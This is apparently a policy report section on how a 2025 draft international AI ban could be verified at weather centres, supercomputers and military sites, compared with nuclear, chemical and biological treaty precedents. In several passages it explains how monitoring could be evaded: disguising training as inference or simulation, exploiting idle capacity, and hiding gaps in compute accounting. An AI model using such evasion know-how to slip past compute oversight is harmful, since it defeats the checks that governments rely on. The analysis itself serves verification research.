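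## Could weather forecasting and physical simulation continue?

A conventional weather forecasting program divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes, called cells, and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each one. It then uses the laws of physics to calculate how these values will change over a short time step, perhaps a few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the time being forecast. Engineers simulate the flow of air over a wing in much the same way.

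The 2025 draft agreement does not prohibit conventional weather forecasting or physical simulation, neither of which involves training or running an AI model. But much of this work now runs on the same chips as AI, and the draft covers "every supercomputer", whatever it calculates. Scher and colleagues chose this rule because they see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. Inspectors would therefore have to check weather centres without stopping the forecasts. AI weather models would not remove the need for simulation, because they learn from historical records that conventional models helped to produce.

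### Why an inference limit would stop a forecast

A large forecast is too much work for one group of chips, so the program assigns each group a block of the map. To update a cell at the edge of its block, a group needs the latest values from the adjacent cell, which belongs to another group. Neighbouring groups therefore swap the values along their shared edges at every time step, and they cannot finish the next step until those values arrive.

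Take a block of 1,000 by 1,000 by 100 cells, with ten variables in each cell and 4 bytes for each variable. The block covers the full height of the atmosphere, so it has neighbours only on its four sides. Each side has 1,000 × 100 cells, and the data sent at each step comes to:

4 × 100,000 × 10 × 4 bytes = 16 megabytes

At ten steps a second, that is 160 megabytes a second. Under the limit of 1 megabyte a second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose for inference, each step would take 16 seconds instead of a tenth of a second. A forecast that normally takes an hour would take almost a week, and much of the period it covered would have passed before it was finished. Saving the results would also be slow, because one full copy of the block's values is 4 gigabytes and would take more than an hour to send.

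Inspectors could raise the limit to 160 megabytes a second, but this would also help someone train a model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a low-communication training method and measured bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, about the same as the traffic from this block. At the higher limit, sending one set of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take 2.3 hours instead of 15 days. If the groups exchanged updates only every 500 steps, as in that test, and each step took 10 seconds, they would compute for 1.4 hours between exchanges. Training would then take less than three times as long as normal, even if the chips sat idle during every exchange.

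Inspectors also could not tell a simulation from AI training by the route of the traffic alone. In a simulation, each group of chips always sends data to the same few neighbours, but a common way of averaging gradients in training also passes them from neighbour to neighbour around a ring.

Smaller simulations avoid the problem because they fit inside one pod, where the limit does not apply. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) analysed 75,703 jobs that ran in March 2025 on Perlmutter, an American supercomputer for open science. About 85 percent used a single machine with four chips. The few large jobs used a disproportionate share of the computing. A pod of 128 H100s has enough memory for about 2,500 blocks like the one above, so it could hold a very detailed global forecast. But a weather centre may need several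 pods working together to finish the forecast on time.

### Numerical precision as a test

Inspectors might be able to recognise a simulation by the precision of its numbers. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits, while a 16-bit number has only three or four. Simulations have traditionally used 64 bits because they repeatedly add tiny changes to large values. Near 288 kelvin, a typical temperature at the Earth's surface, the standard 16-bit format can represent only values a quarter of a degree apart. If the air warmed by a hundredth of a degree at each step, the computer would round every new value back to 288, and the simulated air would never get warmer. AI can work with much less precise numbers, and developers do most training with 16 bits or fewer.

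The draft would let the inspectorate restrict the precision of chips to separate AI from other work. If inspectors could disable all arithmetic below 64 bits, AI would still be possible, but slower. An H100 can perform up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. The table shows how long a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold, would take at 40 percent utilisation.

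| Machine | With 16-bit numbers | With 64-bit numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 14 months |
| Perlmutter (7,168 A100s) | 13 days | 7 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 4 days |

A precision limit would therefore be a serious obstacle at a weather centre with 1,000 chips, but not at one of the largest sites.

Observing which arithmetic units a chip uses would be less disruptive. On Perlmutter, 44 percent of jobs used only the 64-bit units. Another 18 percent used both those and the tensor units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers and do most of the arithmetic in AI. Six percent used only the tensor units. Cankur and colleagues did not sort the jobs into AI and non-AI, so these figures do not show how well this test would tell the two apart. An A100's tensor units can also handle 64-bit numbers, so a job that uses them may well be a simulation.

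Precision is also becoming a less reliable sign of what a chip is doing. ECMWF, the European weather centre, switched its main forecasts mostly from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers in 2021. Cankur and colleagues recommend that other users of 64-bit arithmetic lower the precision of selected calculations, because this can make better use of the chips.

Programs can also build a precise result out of less precise ones. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 using only two-digit numbers, a program can split them into 12, 34, 56 and 78, do four small multiplications, and add the results with the right number of zeros. In 2025, NVIDIA added a routine to its mathematics library that uses this idea to emulate 64-bit matrix multiplication on tensor units. A simulation that used the routine would look much like AI to an inspector who saw only which units were busy.

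Chip designers have a reason to prefer emulation, because 64-bit circuits take up chip space that most AI customers would rather use for something else. NVIDIA's B200 performs about 40 trillion 64-bit operations a second, but the B300, which followed in 2025, performs little more than 1 trillion. If inspectors disabled everything below 64 bits on a B300, a weather centre would have little use for it.

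The draft would also allow a cap on how fast chips calculate. Cankur and colleagues classified 81 percent of Perlmutter's jobs as memory-bound, meaning that fetching data from memory limited their speed more than arithmetic did. A moderate cap on arithmetic would slow these jobs only slightly. It would slow the training of a large model more, because training usually does many calculations with each number it fetches. But the cap would also slow the other 19 percent of jobs, and a violator could compensate by training for longer. The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic is also a poor way to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 inference set-ups fell within the range typical of training.

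### Telling AI jobs from other jobs

Early research on recognising supercomputer jobs aimed to make the machines more efficient. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used one minute of chip readings to identify which of 26 types of neural network a job was training, with at best 93 percent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari cite this work as evidence that classifiers can separate AI from non-AI jobs, but all 3,430 jobs in the data were AI training.

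*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could probably recognise important kinds of AI work from billing and technical data they already have. The paper leaves open how to make this method work against customers who try to evade it.

The two 2026 experiments that separated training from inference also included some non-AI work. Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI group had 25 cases, including an idle chip, sorting, random-number generation and Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves and appear in many weather models. Apart from the idle chip, each case was a single short operation repeated for the whole recording. A real forecast combines many different operations, with pauses while chips wait for values from neighbouring chips or save results. All four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested were meant to make training look like inference,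 not like a simulation.

Rahman and Tajdari's tests were closer to real scientific work. Of their 185 non-AI runs, 65 were scientific, including simulations of how large numbers of bodies, such as stars, pull on one another. Their system first classifies a job as AI or non-AI, relying heavily on its memory use, power draw and sustained use of tensor units. They report accuracy only for separating training from everything else, so we don't know how accurately the system separates AI from non-AI work. Their first classifier usually missed training disguised as scientific work or cryptocurrency mining, but a later version trained on other disguises caught about 99 percent of it.

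If the false-alarm rate of about 3 percent held for whole jobs, inspectors at Perlmutter would have had to examine about 2,300 lawful jobs in March 2025, or 75 a day, which a small team could manage. But neither experiment included a complete weather model, so the rate at a forecasting centre could be much higher.

Supercomputers also have a lot of idle capacity that could be used for hidden work. On Perlmutter, the chips assigned to jobs that used only 64-bit units were active 36 percent of the time on average. In 12 percent of the four-chip jobs, three of the chips did nothing. Anyone accounting for a site's compute would therefore have to explain a lot of unused capacity, even if the operator were honest.

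### Separate halls, other processors, certified codes and receipts

Under Article V of the draft, states should avoid putting AI chips in the same facility as unrelated non-AI computers. The START I treaty of 1991 similarly kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. Scher and colleagues do not consider separation essential, because many data centres already contain both kinds of hardware, and moving it might be harder than inspecting it. Separation would let inspectors enforce a strict interconnect limit in one hall and allow fast links in another, as long as no cable joined them. If the simulation hall contained AI chips, though, it could still be used as a training cluster without modification.

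A weather centre could avoid this by using ordinary server processors. Perlmutter's 3,072 machines without GPUs together match roughly 30 H100s at their top speed with 32-bit numbers, so a training run at the strict threshold would take them about two and a half years. Inspectors would still have to visit, because the total exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, but they could safely leave the fast links in place. The draft lets members trade non-AI chips freely with one another, while sales to outsiders need authorisation. The main drawback is that centres which have already rewritten their programs for GPUs would have to convert them back and probably accept slower forecasts. Some newer server processors also include circuits for AI, so inspectors would have to assess each model.

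A centre could keep its GPUs if inspectors certified the programs it runs. A national weather service runs the same few programs every day, so inspectors could read the code, record its hash and load it through a trusted server. They could then watch for other work by monitoring each chip's electric current, a method Kimpson tested on inference but not on simulations. They would first need to record the current during every phase of the program. When Kimpson left one kind of permitted inference out of the recording, the monitor flagged all inference of that kind. Chip activity also tends to vary during simulations. In the median job on the Perlmutter supercomputer that used only 64-bit units, the least steady chip's average activity was 40 percent of its peak.

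Inspectors could also re-run part of a forecast, but weather models magnify rounding differences. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simulation with the number 0.506 instead of 0.506127, and the simulated weather soon looked nothing like the original. Inspectors would have to reproduce the rounding exactly or re-run only short stretches from saved copies, so that the differences had little time to grow. Certification would be much harder for a supercomputer like Perlmutter, where many research groups run their own programs and change them often.

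A receipt showing that a declared job ran would not be enough for a simulation centre, which would need to show what had not run. The guarantee processor proposed by Petrie and colleagues could in principle sign a statement that nobody had ever trained a model above a given size on a particular set of chips, without revealing anything about the centre's simulations. But the processor would need a reliable way to recognise training. The statement would also not cover inference, so somebody could still use idle chips to run an existing model for restricted research.

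| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate halls | Different limits for AI and simulation | A hall of AI chips can still train models |
| Non-AI processors | Large training runs take years | Slower forecasts and costly rewriting |
| Certified codes | Weather centres keep their GPUs | Impractical for thousands of changing programs |
| Receipts for the absence of training | Simulations stay private | Hardware not yet built |

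A weather service could start with a separate hall and certified codes, then choose non-AI processors when it next replaces its computer. A general research centre would probably have to rely more on classifiers and human reviewers, with a greater risk of missing something.

### Classified and military computers

Inspectors cannot certify programs they are not allowed to read, such as those that simulate nuclear weapons. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and now relies partly on simulations to judge whether its ageing warheads still work. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, runs many of these simulations. It has more than 40,000 AMD chips, each about as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, it could complete a training run at the strict threshold in less than a day.

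The draft would base its inspection rules on a site's sensitivity and how likely it is to be used for AI. Former AI training centres might therefore get the closest attention, while military sites could rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues note that some military and intelligence computers have nothing to do with AI, and that their owners may not want any monitoring. The draft would still require enough information to rule out dangerous AI work. This compromise is reasonable for a small military computer, but less so for El Capitan, which is highly sensitive and fast enough to break the ban in a day.

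Automated checks could also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals, and a fast probe in a weapons laboratory might leak information about a warhead. A slower probe could reduce this risk. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut their data from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from about 97 to 95 percent. They did not measure how much information the slower readings would still leak, which both sides would want to know before installing a probe.

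Other members could reasonably call the lighter rules unfair. A country without nuclear weapons might have to open its weather centre to foreign inspectors, while the United States and China kept inspectors away from some of the world's fastest computers. A government might also classify an ordinary data centre to avoid close inspection.

Equal access would be fairer, but a nuclear power would probably reject an agreement that let its rivals inspect its weapons laboratories. A compromise could limit the size of sites that qualify for the lighter rules. A site with 1,000 H100s restricted to 64-bit arithmetic would need 14 months for a training run at the strict threshold, which would give other countries time to notice. El Capitan is more than 40 times larger than that, so the United States would have to break up the machine or admit more inspectors.

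## What happened to permitted uses under nuclear, chemical and biological agreements?

Governments have permitted civilian uses of weapons technology for about 70 years. Uranium can fuel power stations or bombs, chlorine can disinfect drinking water or kill soldiers, and the tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can grow anthrax. The main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons all allow peaceful work, but they limit and check it in very different ways.

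The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members other than the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspect their nuclear material. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is probably part of the reason, though peaceful programmes have also brought several countries closer to a bomb.

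### India's peaceful reactor

In 1956, before the NPT existed, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS. The United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but on 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor. According to Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986), no other country had made an atomic bomb from materials imported for peaceful use.

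The checks on the reactor were very weak. A declassified American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records the terms, which a Canadian diplomat had shown to US officials in confidence. India's atomic energy commission would keep the records, inspect itself and audit the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but only of plutonium from Canadian fuel. India would also use its own fuel in the reactor, and nobody could tell which fuel the plutonium came from. An American official replied that this amounted to no safeguards.

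The diplomat privately disliked the terms too. He explained that the 1956 agreement had contained no safeguards, and that Canada was by then too deeply involved to insist on them. Canada feared that India would finish the reactor alone and that the reactor would fail, damaging Canada's reputation.

Several people saw the danger before India's 1974 test. In 1968, data from the reactor unsettled visiting Canadian inspectors by suggesting that India was moving towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). The United States warned India in 1970 that it would not regard nuclear explosives as a peaceful use, according to a telegram from the day of the test, Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974). The telegram also cites a 1972 opinion from Canada's nuclear regulator that India could easily divert enough material for a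 first device and pass off the loss as scrap or processing waste. Yet the regulator's chairman thought there was "no chance" of a test under India's leaders at the time, according to a cable from the US embassy in Canada (1972).

India called the explosion peaceful. The claim was more plausible then than it is today, because American and Soviet engineers were testing nuclear explosions for digging canals and releasing natural gas. The NPT forbids members without nuclear weapons to make any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, so they cannot use this defense, but India never joined.

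The 2025 draft agreement's exemption for research on specific applications could lead to similar disputes, because a government could describe almost any project as an application. Canada's experience also suggests that the coalition should settle the terms of inspection before it delivers any chips, while it can still refuse to supply them.

### Accounting for plutonium

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel. Inspectors compare the plutonium that entered the plant with the amount that left and the amount still inside. They call any difference "material unaccounted for". The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets a significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg, roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb from it can't be ruled out.

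Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, examines the problem at Rokkasho, a large Japanese plant designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. Measurement errors at such plants are typically around 1 percent:

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

The uncertainty is therefore ten times the significant quantity, and the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. Suppose they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want a 95 percent chance of detecting a real loss. If the errors follow a bell curve, they have to set the alarm at 1.645 times the uncertainty, and a loss has to be twice that size to trigger it 95 percent of the time. The smallest detectable loss is then 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. Lyman cites a 1990 estimate of 246 kg by Marvin Miller of MIT, who used the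 same formula.

Compute accounting, which compares declared jobs with everything a facility's chips could have done, has a similar problem. The table uses the earlier example of a facility with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent utilisation.

| | Large reprocessing plant | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Total in a year | 8 tonnes of plutonium | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 1 percent of the total | 80 kg | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
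| Amount that matters | 8 kg, for one bomb | 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold |
| How many times that amount 1 percent could hide | 10 | 12 |

Unused computing time cannot be stored as plutonium can, but a violator can save a partly trained model and continue training it the following month, so small thefts of computing still add up. More frequent checks help if errors are random, because some cancel out, but they help much less against an operator who overstates every job's running time by 1 percent.

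The IAEA distinguishes between items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count, and bulk material, such as plutonium in a tank, which they have to measure. Inspectors can count chips, but they have to measure the work the chips do, as they do with bulk material.

Nuclear inspectors supplement accounting with other checks. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a small German plant where inspectors also recorded activity in 25 tanks. To hide a diversion, an operator would have had to falsify many of these records consistently. At Japan's Tokai plant, the IAEA kept an inspector on every shift.

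Tokai's designers gave safeguards little priority, and adding them later was difficult. Researchers began studying a faster form of accounting for the plant in 1978, but the IAEA did not introduce it until 1991. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that inspectors should help design a plant from the start. Under the 2025 draft, nearly all the first inspected facilities would be existing data centres, and states would have only 120 days to move their chips into them. New equipment should at least be easier to install in a data centre than in a radioactive plant, and operators already replace their chips every few years.

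### When the numbers don't match

Inspectors who find a discrepancy must still decide what to do about it. By 1994, a fuel factory at Tokai had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, much of it probably stuck to the equipment. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes in which staff handled plutonium and measure what was inside. According to Lyman, the operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then shut the factory down and spent more than two years and $100 million on cleaning and new equipment.

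In 2003, Japan disclosed a 206 kg plutonium discrepancy at the Tokai reprocessing plant, later revised to 59 kg. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA was still confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium. At Britain's Thorp plant, a leak of about 190 kg of plutonium inside the building went unnoticed for eight months, although the operator had said its near-real-time accounting was fully working.

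None of these cases is known to have involved theft, but they show how tempting it is to blame a measurement error and keep a valuable plant running. The 2025 draft is stricter, since it would require operators to switch off chips that inspectors could not verify. However, enforcing this rule over every unexplained gap of 1 percent would cause constant disputes, so inspectors might come to tolerate such gaps, as nuclear inspectors did.

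Accounting also covers only the material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member with inspected facilities, had a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access so they can look for undeclared nuclear work. An AI inspectorate would need similar powers from the start.

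### Chemicals in the right types and quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for "purposes not prohibited", which include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The types and quantities must also be consistent with the stated purpose.

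Nitrogen mustard is closely related to mustard gas, but doctors have used it to treat lymphoma. Medical use can justify a hospital holding a few grams, but not a warehouse full. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore limits each country to a combined total of 1 tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals. Rules are looser for more common chemicals such as thiodiglycol, which is an ingredient in some inks and can be turned into mustard gas. A factory must declare its thiodiglycol production above 1 tonne a year, and routine inspections start above 10 tonnes.

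The same test could help AI inspectors. In the earlier example, a hospital group needed about 8 × 10^20 FLOP to summarise 200,000 patient records. If it booked 10^24 FLOP for the job, more than 1,000 times as much, inspectors could ask why without reading any of the records. The test would not detect somebody using the expected amount of computing for the wrong purpose.

Defining weapons by purpose also lets the convention cover new inventions. In 2018, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent, which was not yet on the convention's lists. The convention already prohibited its use as a poison. Members added Novichok agents to the lists the following year, mainly so that the stricter rules on declarations and quantities would apply. The 2025 draft's research restrictions would likewise cover methods not yet invented.

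The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well for declared weapons but less well for ordinary chemicals. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared weapons, but like every other country it could keep chlorine for treating water. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Inspectors could not have prevented this by removing the chlorine, because the population needed it.

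Like chlorine, a general AI model is useful to almost everyone. But people usually notice a chlorine attack, and investigators can collect samples and interview survivors. Someone who used a permitted model to find a better training algorithm might leave no evidence outside a private file.

Members of the convention can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, but none did so in the first 25 years. Governments may have feared making a false accusation or provoking a retaliatory inspection of their own sites. The right to inspect hidden data centres might likewise go unused unless the inspectorate could act without one government first accusing another.

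### Biological research without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar rule about types and quantities and allows work for protective and other peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. It hid much of this work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that also did real work on medicines and vaccines. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, a plant that officially served agriculture could produce anthrax by the tonne. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat.

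Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. His defection supports the case for whistleblowers in an AI agreement, but the delay shows how long a determined state can keep a large project secret. A secret AI project that relied on permitted models instead of staff would have far fewer potential defectors. Under the 2025 draft, the United States and China would also each have a veto over the inspectorate, as the Soviet Union did over complaints about its biological weapons.

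Access to the buildings would not have been enough, because much of the same equipment can make both vaccines and biological weapons. In Iraq, UN inspectors had unusually strong powers after the Gulf War, and they visited the Al Hakam plant, which Iraq said made animal feed. Their breakthrough came from purchasing records, which showed that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year, and inspectors could not find about 17 tonnes of what it had bought. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons.

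*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for similar mismatches in customs records. If a region imported far more AI chips than its declared data centres could use, inspectors would have reason to look for an undeclared data centre. These records would be less useful for finding restricted research on a permitted model, because that research requires no unusual purchases.

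### Iran's limited enrichment

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the closest precedent for leaving dangerous equipment in place under strict limits. Its main purpose was to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Machines called centrifuges enrich it by removing the other atoms. If all the uranium-235 stayed in, about 190 of the original 1,000 atoms would remain at 3.67 percent enrichment, 12 at 60 percent and 8 at 90 percent, a level suitable for weapons. A country that has enriched uranium to 60 percent has therefore done nearly all the work needed to make it suitable for weapons.

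The Iran nuclear deal capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, which is enough for power stations. It also limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium to about 203 kg, containing 7.4 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so Iran could not have made a bomb from its permitted stock alone. The deal also reduced the number of centrifuges, and together these limits raised Iran's estimated breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

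Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, for 15 years and to convert the plant into a research centre. Some of its centrifuges would separate harmless isotopes for medicine and industry. But about 1,000 centrifuges stayed there, so the conversion was easy to reverse.

Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran resumed enriching uranium at Fordow in November 2019 and reached 60 percent enrichment at another site in 2021. In early 2023, an American defence official said Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days.

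An AI data centre would be even easier to convert back. To switch from inference to training, an operator would need different software and faster links between the chips, and could restore both quickly after expelling the inspectors. The facility described earlier, with 100,000 H100s, could then reach the strict threshold in about seven hours. A run of that size would not produce superintelligence, so the real breakout time would be longer, but nobody knows how much longer. If governments wanted a year's warning, they might have to remove some chips or dismantle the networks that link the chips.

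### From inspections to air strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined the attacks. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. As of November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, and the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

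EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can also no longer establish the size or location of Iran's uranium stock. The agency's last estimate, for the day the bombing began, was 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent. That would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

A second war began in February 2026. In June, IAEA head Rafael Grossi expected inspections to resume under an interim agreement between the United States and Iran, according to Pandey's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026). But in September, Iran rejected routine inspections as "materially impracticable" under continued attack, the Iranian state outlet Press TV reported in *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026). The IAEA's board has since reported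 Iran to the Security Council.

The 2025 AI draft would gather chips partly so that other states could disable them if a government broke the ban. Iran's case suggests that an attack could disable buildings and equipment, but that inspections would be lost as a result. The prospect of attack might also discourage honest declarations, because a government could see its register of data centres as a list of targets. An attack would be less effective against software, since a copy of a model's weights could survive on a few disks elsewhere.

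### Where uranium and software differ

The nuclear comparison works best for chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that each sensitive civilian good on the main nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Chips may therefore be easier to control at the source than nuclear equipment.

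Nuclear bombs have not become easier to make in the way AI models have. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kg for decades. If it had fallen by a factor of six a year, as the computing needed for a given AI capability has, it would have dropped to about 220 grams after two years. No reprocessing plant could have accounted for its plutonium that precisely.

A single theft is more serious with AI models than with nuclear material, because models can be copied. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium gives the thief enough for about one bomb and leaves the plant 8 kg short. A stolen copy of a model can be copied again without limit, and inspectors would still find the original in place. In 2015 Iran lengthened its breakout time by shipping about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. Handing over a model's weights would not have a comparable effect, because the owner could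 secretly keep a copy. In this respect software is more like bacteria, since a tiny hidden sample can grow into a large supply.

Inspectors can also measure how close uranium is to weapons grade. Reactor fuel enriched to 3.67 percent cannot produce a nuclear explosion, whatever its owner intends. A narrow protein model is somewhat like low-enriched fuel, but a general model has no equivalent, because the abilities that make it good at programming also help with AI research.
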